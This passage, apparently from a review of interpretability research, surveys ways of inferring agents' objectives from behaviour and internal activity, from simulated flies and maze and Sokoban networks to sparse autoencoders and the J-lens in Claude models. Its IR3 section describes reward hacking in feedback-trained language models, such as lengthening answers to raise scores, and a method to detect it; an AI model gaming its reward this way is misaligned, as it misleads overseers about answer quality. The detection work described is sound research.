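Nine of the 20 objectives failed on behaviour alone, because they produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. Others looked better from outside. One called APT roughly matched the real flies' average balance of left and right turns, but not how much individual flies differed. Another, MAX, produced flies whose turns were 92% predictable from their earlier movements, but their internal activity predicted turns less well than the real flies' did. Two objectives came close to the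 real flies or exceeded them on both measures:

| | Turns predicted from internal activity | Turns predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| NGU | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. Kutscher and colleagues favour DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"). It gives a simulated fly a label and rewards it for reaching states from which a second network can guess the label, and for otherwise acting as randomly as possible. Flies with different labels develop different habits, and nine of them covered much of the range of left and right preferences in the real flies. In DIAYN's network, the difference between two patterns of activity correlated with turning ($r = 0.15$), and their sum correlated with forward speed ($r = 0.41$). The correlations were 0.19 and 0.43 for the two sides of the real region, and 0.02 and 0.11 for an untrained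 network.

DIAYN was the best of the 20, but its match to the real flies is weaker after accounting for guessing. Kutscher and colleagues stress that the ratio between the two percentages is 1.10 for both the real and simulated flies, but 50 points of each percentage come from guessing. Counting only the points above 50, the ratio is 1.57 for the real flies and 1.30 for DIAYN. The simulated flies were also far more predictable than the real ones, though noise in the brain recordings may explain part of that.

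Another explanation, not among the 20, is that small differences in wiring between the left and right sides of the brain could give each fly its own turning preference, without an objective that favours variety. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may favour a population of flies that explore in different ways. Variety would then be a tendency that evolution produced, and no single fly would need to represent it.

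### Rebuilding a language model's reward

An observer can also let a network learn the reward instead of listing candidate rewards. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may learn reward hacking, which means using shortcuts, such as writing longer answers, that raise its score without making the answers better.

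Beigi and colleagues compare the language model after this training, $\pi_E$, with the same model before it, $\pi_0$. They assume that training raised the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ according to its reward:

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that the original model gives a long answer 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, and that training changes this to 60% and 40%. The long answer has become three times as likely and the short one half as likely, so the reward for the long answer must be higher by $\beta \ln 6$, or about $1.8\beta$. Adding the same amount to both rewards would change nothing. Nor does the shift show whether the reward favoured length or the extra detail that came with it.

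In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a new reward network instead of calculating these probabilities. The network learns to pick out the trained model's answer when it is mixed in with several from the original model. Its scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher in every setup they tested. A fresh language model trained on the reconstructed reward won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the model they were imitating.

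They then split each score into contributions from separate features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They flag features that contribute unusually strongly to the scores of known examples of reward hacking. These features identified hacked answers with a precision above 90%.

The features come from the reward network that Beigi and colleagues trained, and they use only the language model's answers. The method therefore inspects the observer's own hypothesis about behaviour rather than the language model's internal state. It also can't detect a tendency that the model had before the feedback training, because that tendency cancels when the observer compares the versions from before and after. Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards could produce the same behaviour, and require only that theirs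 explains the change. That is good enough for repairing a known fault, but much less reassuring to someone looking for an objective that nobody has thought of, since the diagnosis depends on having examples of the fault.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

A search through a family of candidates returns the one that fits best, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the agent at the two boxes has only a habit of pressing after two steps at box 1 and three at box 2. An optimist and an accurate agent with a small penalty for pressing both fit this behaviour perfectly, so the observer will report a belief or a penalty that the agent doesn't have. The stiffer button would expose the mistake, because the agent would keep pressing after two steps, whereas one candidate should stop pressing and the other should wait for ten steps.

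The candidates may also include one that is close to the right one but not the right one itself. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that a very slight error in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, if an almost indifferent agent goes left 50.1% of the time, the nearly rational model implies that it prefers left. If a slight bias in its gait lowers that to 49.9%, the same model implies that it prefers right.

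Pitkow accepts that when behaviour seems irrational, "it could be just that we didn't find the right reason", and he wants to add the limits of the animal's brain to the models. A larger family of models is more likely to include the correct one, but it also lets more explanations fit the same behaviour. A family that allowed every possible belief could make almost any action look rational. The observer would then be unable to infer the animal's rewards from its behaviour alone, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

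She can at least use internal measurements to tell when her list is incomplete, though she still has to think of what to add. The list is incomplete if changing a signal reliably changes what the agent does and the signal matches no belief, cost or reward in any of her models.

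## Game-playing and navigating agents: finding the represented target

In the foraging studies, researchers inferred what an agent wanted from its behaviour, then looked for matching signals inside it. With a trained network, researchers can also start with the internal activity and look for a representation of the place or outcome the network is heading towards. That place or outcome would be its objective in the sense of a represented target.

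Such a target may last for only one episode, meaning one run through a maze or one level of a game. A thermostat's dial holds a target temperature, but the person who turns it down before a holiday chooses the setting to serve a more lasting objective, such as saving money. An observer could find, read and turn the dial without learning anything about that objective.

### A network trained to find cheese

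Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) say in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that they were the first to locate a goal inside a trained policy network, a network that chooses an agent's actions. Langosco and colleagues had trained this one by reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it takes a small colour picture of the maze as input.

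During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Heading for the cheese and heading for that corner were therefore nearly indistinguishable, as with the maze agent that had only seen red doors. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and towards the top right in others.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and looked at how the channels changed. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active wherever the cheese was.

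An observer who recorded ten of the 128 channels at random would miss all eleven with a probability of

$$\frac{117}{128}\times\frac{116}{127}\times\cdots\times\frac{108}{119}\approx 0.39.$$

With 20 channels, the probability of missing every cheese channel falls to 14%, and with 30 it is just under 5%. This is a much milder problem than the one-in-a-thousand code in motor cortex. It gets worse if the observer records single activations instead of whole channels. A random 100 of the 32,768 activations would include about nine from the cheese channels, but each of those covers only one spot on the map. If one activation per channel responds to any given cheese position, the sample has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. An observer who did record a cheese channel would still need to think of moving the cheese to find out what the channel represents.

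### Moving the target without moving the cheese

To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. They then checked the network's most likely move at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

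A second comparison was less clear. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The effects may be small because the cheese's position makes no difference to the best move at many squares. But replacing the cheese channels had a bigger effect than replacing the others even when the cheese position was the same, so the cheese channels probably carry some other information too, as Mini and colleagues accept.

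They then set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and tried every open square as a target. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to each move on the direct route. On 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. On a ten-step route, these scores correspond to only a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of reaching the target without a wrong move, though the network can still arrive after a detour. It was hardest to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

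Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other circuits that track the cheese, which the researchers hadn't found. They call the representation redundant and distributed because many channels carry the same information, editing more of them has a larger effect, and even all eleven are only part of the representation.

### Cheese, corner or both

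Mini and colleagues also studied what determined whether the network went to the cheese or the corner. In 5,239 mazes with a decision square, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was few steps away, close in a straight line, or near the top-right corner. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because an efficient route depends only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues are less certain of this effect, but they suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it.

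"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. But one goal could also produce this switching. Suppose an agent gives each square points for being close to the cheese and to the corner, then heads for the square with the highest total. It will go to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The agent's choices alone don't show whether it has one goal or several, just as a foraging mouse's choices fit many different rewards.

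Interventions further support the idea of two goals. The researchers recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference (the "cheese vector") from the layer's activity while the network was running. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go to the corner. Each change still had its effect when both were made at once, so the two attractions can at least be adjusted separately.

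Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector seems to encode the cheese's location rather than how strongly the network tends to move toward it.

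That leaves the lasting objective mostly unexplained. An edit to channel 55 redirects the network only because the network is already disposed to go where that channel is active, and a recording of the channel in one maze doesn't show how far that disposition extends. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks with the same reward, varying only the size of the region where the cheese could appear. The two networks with the smallest regions (a single square and a 2×2 block) did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block at all. Testing the networks in new mazes revealed this limit, which could not have been inferred from the reward.

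### A search that found reflexes

The maze network's target is always a place. *Searching for Goals*, a write-up of preliminary experiments, looked for a more general kind of target in an agent with more to do. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and had about 5 million weights. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which players gather resources, craft tools, fight monsters and earn rewards for many different achievements.

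The idea was that the agent might keep its current goal in some part of its activity, where a researcher could overwrite it. Linear probes trained on this activity predicted with high accuracy what the agent would gather, craft or achieve next. But probes trained only on the game's observations did just as well, because a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activity did not make it pursue different goals.

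The write-up concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe result isn't enough to support this, because if a goal is obvious from the screen, both probes will find it whether or not the agent represents it. The failure to redirect the agent is better evidence, but only against linear representations of the goals the researcher had thought of.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make the original do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. When the agent received the weights for two rewards, it mostly pursued both.

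The write-up interprets these weights as reflexes tied to specific goals. Extra training on coal, for example, may just strengthen habits that are useful for getting coal. There was no sign of a general planner that could be given any goal. Because the weights came from the extra training, they show how little has to change to give the agent a new tendency, but they are weaker evidence about the tendencies it had before.

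An agent's weights stay fixed while it plays, so a tendency stored in them need not appear as a signal that changes during the game. An observer could record every unit for the whole game without seeing the tendency.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a network that plays Sokoban very well although it has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The most studied version has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a map of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before every move and carries its activity over from one move to the next.

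The network behaves as if it plans. For instance, it solves more levels if researchers make it wait before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a much smaller version, with one layer that runs once per move, also benefits from waiting and has a plan in its activity, though only a short-term one.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded the agent's plan one square at a time. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction used only the 32 activations at that square. With five possible answers (four directions and "never"), each probe had just 160 weights, too few to compute much itself. These probes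 did far better than probes applied directly to the board, so this time the activations contained information that a simple reading of the input did not provide.

When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. Some routes ran into an obstacle, and the network then replaced them. When the researchers forced the network to stand still for five moves, the decoded plan became steadily better at predicting the network's later actions.

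They then tried to change the network's plan by editing its activity. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activity at each square of the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes.

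| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between untrained probes, but trained probes did clearly better on average in every layer. The network was therefore using the plan, or at least the activity that the probes had found.

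In every successful case, the network still put the boxes on the targets. The edits changed how it did this but not its goal.

### Most of the channels, and most of the mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe because many single channels each stand for one direction. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, the plan is to push a box right from that square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and sorted them as follows.

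| What the channel shows | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The labels cover 75 of the 96 channels, or 78%. To see how much the rest matter, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37, which include all the unlabelled ones, lowered it by 10.5%. Group size doesn't fully explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. So the unlabelled channels can't be storing much of the plan, though the 10.5% loss means that solving levels doesn't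 depend on the path channels alone.

They also compared edits to the channels with edits based on probes, measuring how often each kind made the agent take a different action that they had chosen.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, last stage before the output | 99.7% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Box-path probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-path probe | 20.7% |

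Taufeeque and colleagues say that the probes found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This seems fair for the agent's path. For the box's path, however, the gap is under four percentage points, each figure has a margin of error of more than two points, and Bush and colleagues' edits with probes often worked. It would be more accurate to say that the probes found the causal channels mixed with some others.

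Forcing the next-move channels has the highest score in the table and works almost every time, but it gives no information about where the agent was going. Similarly, holding a thermostat's furnace contact closed runs the furnace whatever temperature is set.

Because each channel has a simple meaning, the researchers could read the planning procedure from the weights that connect the channels. Some weights activate the path channels beside boxes and targets. Others copy activity from one square to the next in the channel's direction, extending a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls contribute negative activity, which stops the path and can spread back along it until the whole dead end is gone. When two routes compete for the same box, the more active channel suppresses the other.

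This account led to useful predictions. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its plans failed on much larger ones. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped it maintain longer paths, and it solved a 40×40 level. When the researchers cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active, as expected. They also found the main parts of the procedure in four other separately trained networks.

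### Is there an objective in the Sokoban network?

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, meaning that it searches over plans and scores them by a mesa-objective.

The evidence for the search is very good, but the mesa-objective is harder to identify. In training, each move reduced the reward by 0.1, so a network that scored plans by the training reward would give long routes lower scores. But in the path channels, a long route can be as strongly active as a short one, and the network favors short routes only because they are finished first.

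For example, suppose paths grow by one square per pass from each end. A route of six squares joins up after three passes and a route of ten after five. By then the shorter route has begun to suppress the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing effect to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The network favours short routes in almost any ordinary level, but this trained-in preference lies in the timing of the search, so an observer who looked in the path channels for a score that falls with distance would not find one.

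The same goes for the aim of the game. Some channels show where the targets are in the current level, and this information applies only to that episode. The rule that boxes should go to targets is in the weights, which start a path at every target and every box in every level. Nobody has found a separate place in the network where that rule could be replaced with another, such as keeping boxes away from targets. *Searching for Goals* describes this kind of retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban, which is plausible because the game has never required the network to pursue a different aim.

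Whether the network has a mesa-objective depends on how the term is defined. The network builds, rejects and chooses plans internally, and it reliably favours plans that solve the level, which is enough under a loose definition. A stricter definition requires an explicit score that the network could in principle apply to any plan, and the evidence for that is weaker so far.

### A language model that reads a map

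A language model can receive a different goal with every prompt, so its target in an episode can more easily differ from its lasting tendencies. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid written as text and told it to move from A to G in as few steps as possible. On each turn, it wrote some reasoning and then gave one move. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from empty rooms to dense mazes.

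To test how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on its activity at the end of the prompt. Given a square's coordinates, each probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A small neural network did this with 75.7% accuracy on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded map nearly always marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marked several neighbouring squares. The top prediction for either position was less than two squares off on average.

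The prompt spelled out the entire grid, so it isn't surprising that the model had an internal map of it. But the map was imprecise, so a move that is wrong on the real grid might be right on the map, in which case the model is pursuing the goal sensibly with bad information. Of these wrong moves, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of the failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

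That may be true, but if the model acts on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid, and overall they fit it slightly worse. The reported percentages imply that on 15×15 grids, about 13 moves in 100 were right only on the decoded map and about 13 only on the real grid. On 7×7 grids, roughly 1 in 100 was right only on the decoded map and 8 or 9 only on the real grid. The decoded map is therefore no better a guide to the model's behaviour than the real grid, and on small grids it is much worse. The probe may be losing detail that the model has.

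Arghal and colleagues have a similar explanation. They point out that picking only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. But a longer list of candidates also makes any move more likely to fit one of them, so this result isn't conclusive.

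They also tried to decode the model's plan, up to ten moves ahead, from its activity at a single moment. The decoder had to produce all the moves at once, so that it couldn't predict each move from the previous one.

| Decoded from the model's activity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the grid identified correctly | 75% | 60% |
| First move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
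| First five moves all correct | 7.3% | lower |
| Typical error in distance to the goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

Random guessing would get the first move right 25% of the time and the first five right about 0.1% of the time. This is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares, so a decoder that recovered only the rough direction of the goal would easily beat it. With 300 test runs, 7.3% is about 22 runs. The model's activity clearly contains its next move and some information about later moves, but far less than the complete routes that Bush and colleagues read from the Sokoban network.

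As the model reasons, its internal activity appears to carry less information about the map and more about the next move, so the best time to look for the target is before the model has decided what to do. An observer who recorded only the last moment before each move would predict the move better but have a worse idea of where the model was heading.

The researchers intervened by taking activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copying it into the original run. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers together always changed it. Copying every layer's activity for the grid is close to giving the model a different grid to read, so this result confirms that the model uses the grid but doesn't show which part of the model's activity holds the target.

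### The pull of a useless key

Arghal and colleagues found their best hint of a lasting tendency in the model's behaviour. In one version of the task, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The prompt asked for the shortest route, yet the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

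The researchers conjecture that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't fully override this. If so, G is the target for the episode, while the model's attraction to keys has a more permanent source. A probe that reads the position of G perfectly would not detect that attraction. The researchers noticed it because they changed the environment to put the keys in conflict with G, as a maze with blue doors would.

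### Subgoals inferred from other agents' behaviour

In the language-model study, the goal was written in the prompt. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models, which predict the next item in a series, on recordings of expert agents. Some agents moved around a grid and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. Each agent had to visit coloured locations in a particular order, but the recordings contained only what it saw and did, not the order, the current subgoal or the reward.

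To predict an agent's next action well, a model has to estimate where the agent is going. Suppose the agent's subgoal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent moves towards it 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. Each step to the right multiplies the odds that the subgoal is on the right by four. After three such steps, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

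The models appear to do something like this. In the grid world, a linear probe could read the agent's current subgoal from the model's activity at a single moment, and the probe's confidence rose as the agent took more steps. The probe improved with each layer up to the fourth of six and stayed good until the last.

The researchers then tested whether they could use the subgoals to steer. They trained a separate controller for each subgoal, which adds a linear function of the model's activity back to that activity:

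$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e,$$

where $e$ is the activity in one layer and $U^{(g)}$ is a matrix of weights for subgoal $g$. They left the model itself unchanged. Under the right controller, a model that had only learned to predict other agents would itself walk to the chosen location. By switching controllers at the right moments, Kobayashi and colleagues got it to complete longer routes than any in its training data, with the subgoals in new orders.

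The controllers worked best in the middle layers of the model and less well near the end, even though the probe could still read the subgoal there. By the later layers, the model has probably begun to turn the subgoal into a particular action, so changing the subgoal has less effect. An observer who chose a layer by probe accuracy could therefore pick one where the subgoal has little influence on behaviour.

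The probe reads the model's belief about another agent's subgoal, but under a controller the same kind of information directs the model's own movements. The activity at that moment need not show whose subgoal it represents. A language model trained on human writing may likewise represent the aims of the people it is writing about, so finding an aim in its activity doesn't show that the aim is the model's own.

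In the steering experiments, the researchers also chose the order of the subgoals themselves, using the true labels. They later trained a second network to choose the subgoals. It first learned, without labels, to produce controllers and to switch between them at sensible times, and then learned from rewards which controllers to use in a new task. In this combined system, the second network selects among the targets that the sequence model contains. An observer who recorded only the sequence model could follow every subgoal, but to find out what the whole sequence was for, she would have to examine the second network, or change the task and see which subgoals it chose instead.

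## How much of a language model current tools can read

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record the activity of every unit, but can interpret only part of the recording. Gemma 2 9B, an open model that Google released in 2024, is small by current standards. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a vector of 3,584 numbers (the residual stream), which each of its 42 layers reads and updates. Recording this vector after every layer for a thousand tokens produces about 150 million numbers.

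### From neurons to features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, which is possible because only a few concepts are present at once. Each concept corresponds to a direction in state space, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and different concepts share neurons.

A toy model with two units can represent three concepts as directions, with French text at (1, 0), computer code at (0, 1) and legal language at (0.6, 0.8). Unit 1 responds to both French and legal language, so its activity alone can't show which one is present.

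A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give its general form:

$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The list $h$ has many more entries than $x$, but $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each entry of $h$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. In one common version, training minimises

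$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the price of each.

Suppose the activity in the toy model is (3.4, 3.7), $\lambda$ is 1, and the autoencoder has learned all three directions. French at 3.4 plus code at 3.7 reconstructs the activity exactly and gives a loss of 2. Legal language at 5 gives (3, 4), with a squared error of $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, and the loss is only 1.25. The single feature therefore has the lower loss, and it leaves just 1% of the activity's squared length unexplained.

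But the text might really have been a contract with a French phrase in it, with legal language at 4.625 and French at 0.625. Those strengths also give exactly (3.4, 3.7). Including both would incur a penalty of 2, so the French goes into the error. Real signals can be left out this way if they are too faint to justify the penalty. A signal that never changes, such as a fixed objective, won't get a feature either (PCA misses it too), because the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ absorbs it without a penalty.

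### The unexplained remainder

Engels and colleagues call the unexplained activity "dark matter". They studied existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activity vectors. They used 150,000 of the vectors to fit a linear regression that predicts the autoencoder's error from the model's activity, and tested it on the rest.

A regression predicting the autoencoders' errors explained between 15% and 72% of their variance, depending on the autoencoder. It should have failed if the errors were just noise. A similar regression explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the errors' size. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

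The predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, presumably because a larger dictionary includes features that a smaller one misses. In the middle layers, however, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different widths when the number of active features was held fixed, though it fell somewhat in other layers. If the middle-layer trend continues, widening the dictionary will never remove the unpredictable part.

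The predictable and unpredictable parts may differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small and come from one starting autoencoder, so they're only suggestive.

The remainder affects what the model writes. Replacing the activity with its reconstruction makes next-token predictions worse, and adding back either part of the error repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. Half of the error can be predicted but still not read, because the regression that predicts it is, for Gemma 2 9B, a table of nearly 13 million unlabelled weights.

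### Attribution graphs and simple probes

Features describe a model's internal state, but researchers also want to know how one state leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build a "replacement model", in which more interpretable components imitate parts of the original. They then trace which features influenced which others on a given prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph.

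In 2025, attribution graphs gave researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built the tool, chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure isn't an estimate of how much of the model they understand. The graphs take as given which earlier words the model attends to, so they can't explain why it attended to one word rather than another. On many prompts, that is the main thing to explain. The team later developed a method that explains some of it.

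Other results from 2025 raised doubts about whether features were worth the effort. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from the activity of Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it hadn't been trained on. Probes that used autoencoder features did worse on these unfamiliar kinds. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, including cases with few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoder features did better on some tasks but gave no consistent advantage.

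The toy model shows how a probe can outperform an autoencoder. A probe with weights $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives zero for legal language at any strength and 0.5 for the contract with the French phrase, so it detects the signal that the autoencoder discarded. But a probe needs labelled examples, so a dictionary of features has an advantage when looking for an objective that nobody has thought of. Researchers have used such dictionaries to find objectives planted in language models.

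### Words that a model is ready to say

All of this might matter less if a small part of the activity carried out most of the important computation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claim to have found such a part in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it alters the final layer at that token and later ones, and a matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) describes how. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over tokens and a thousand prompts:

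$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Averaging removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the model's final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces a ranked list of tokens for any moment.

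The J-space is the set of all activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with non-negative weights. It is not an ordinary subspace. There are more directions than dimensions, so without this limit they could typically produce any activity. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are active at a typical moment, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

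### Swapping one concept for another

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6. On 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

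These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, because other directions might have worked as well. To test this, the researchers averaged activity over prompts that implied each hidden concept, which gave them a direction for the concept without using the J-lens. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What they swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Answers that changed as intended |
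|---|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 85–90% | 6% |

The last row is the most convincing. The remainder had some effect, but nearly all of that effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention cut accuracy almost to zero on two-step questions but barely reduced it on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar.

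*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an independent replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but suggests that some of the evidence may not carry over between models. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that replication failed on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The two results are compatible if only larger models have a J-space that works this way. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

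### Does an objective have to appear there?

If a model represents a target, changing that target should often change the steps leading up to it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "coming fight". The word "fight" was in the readout before the model began that line. Replacing the represented word with "light" made the line end in "morning light", so changing the target also changed the word before it.

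A trained-in tendency, by contrast, can rely on information that does not appear in the J-space readout. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked the model for the count, and swapping those numbers changed its answer.

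A word can appear in the readout without driving the behaviour it seems to describe. The word "Spanish" appeared whenever the model read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" made the model name the language as French and pick Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

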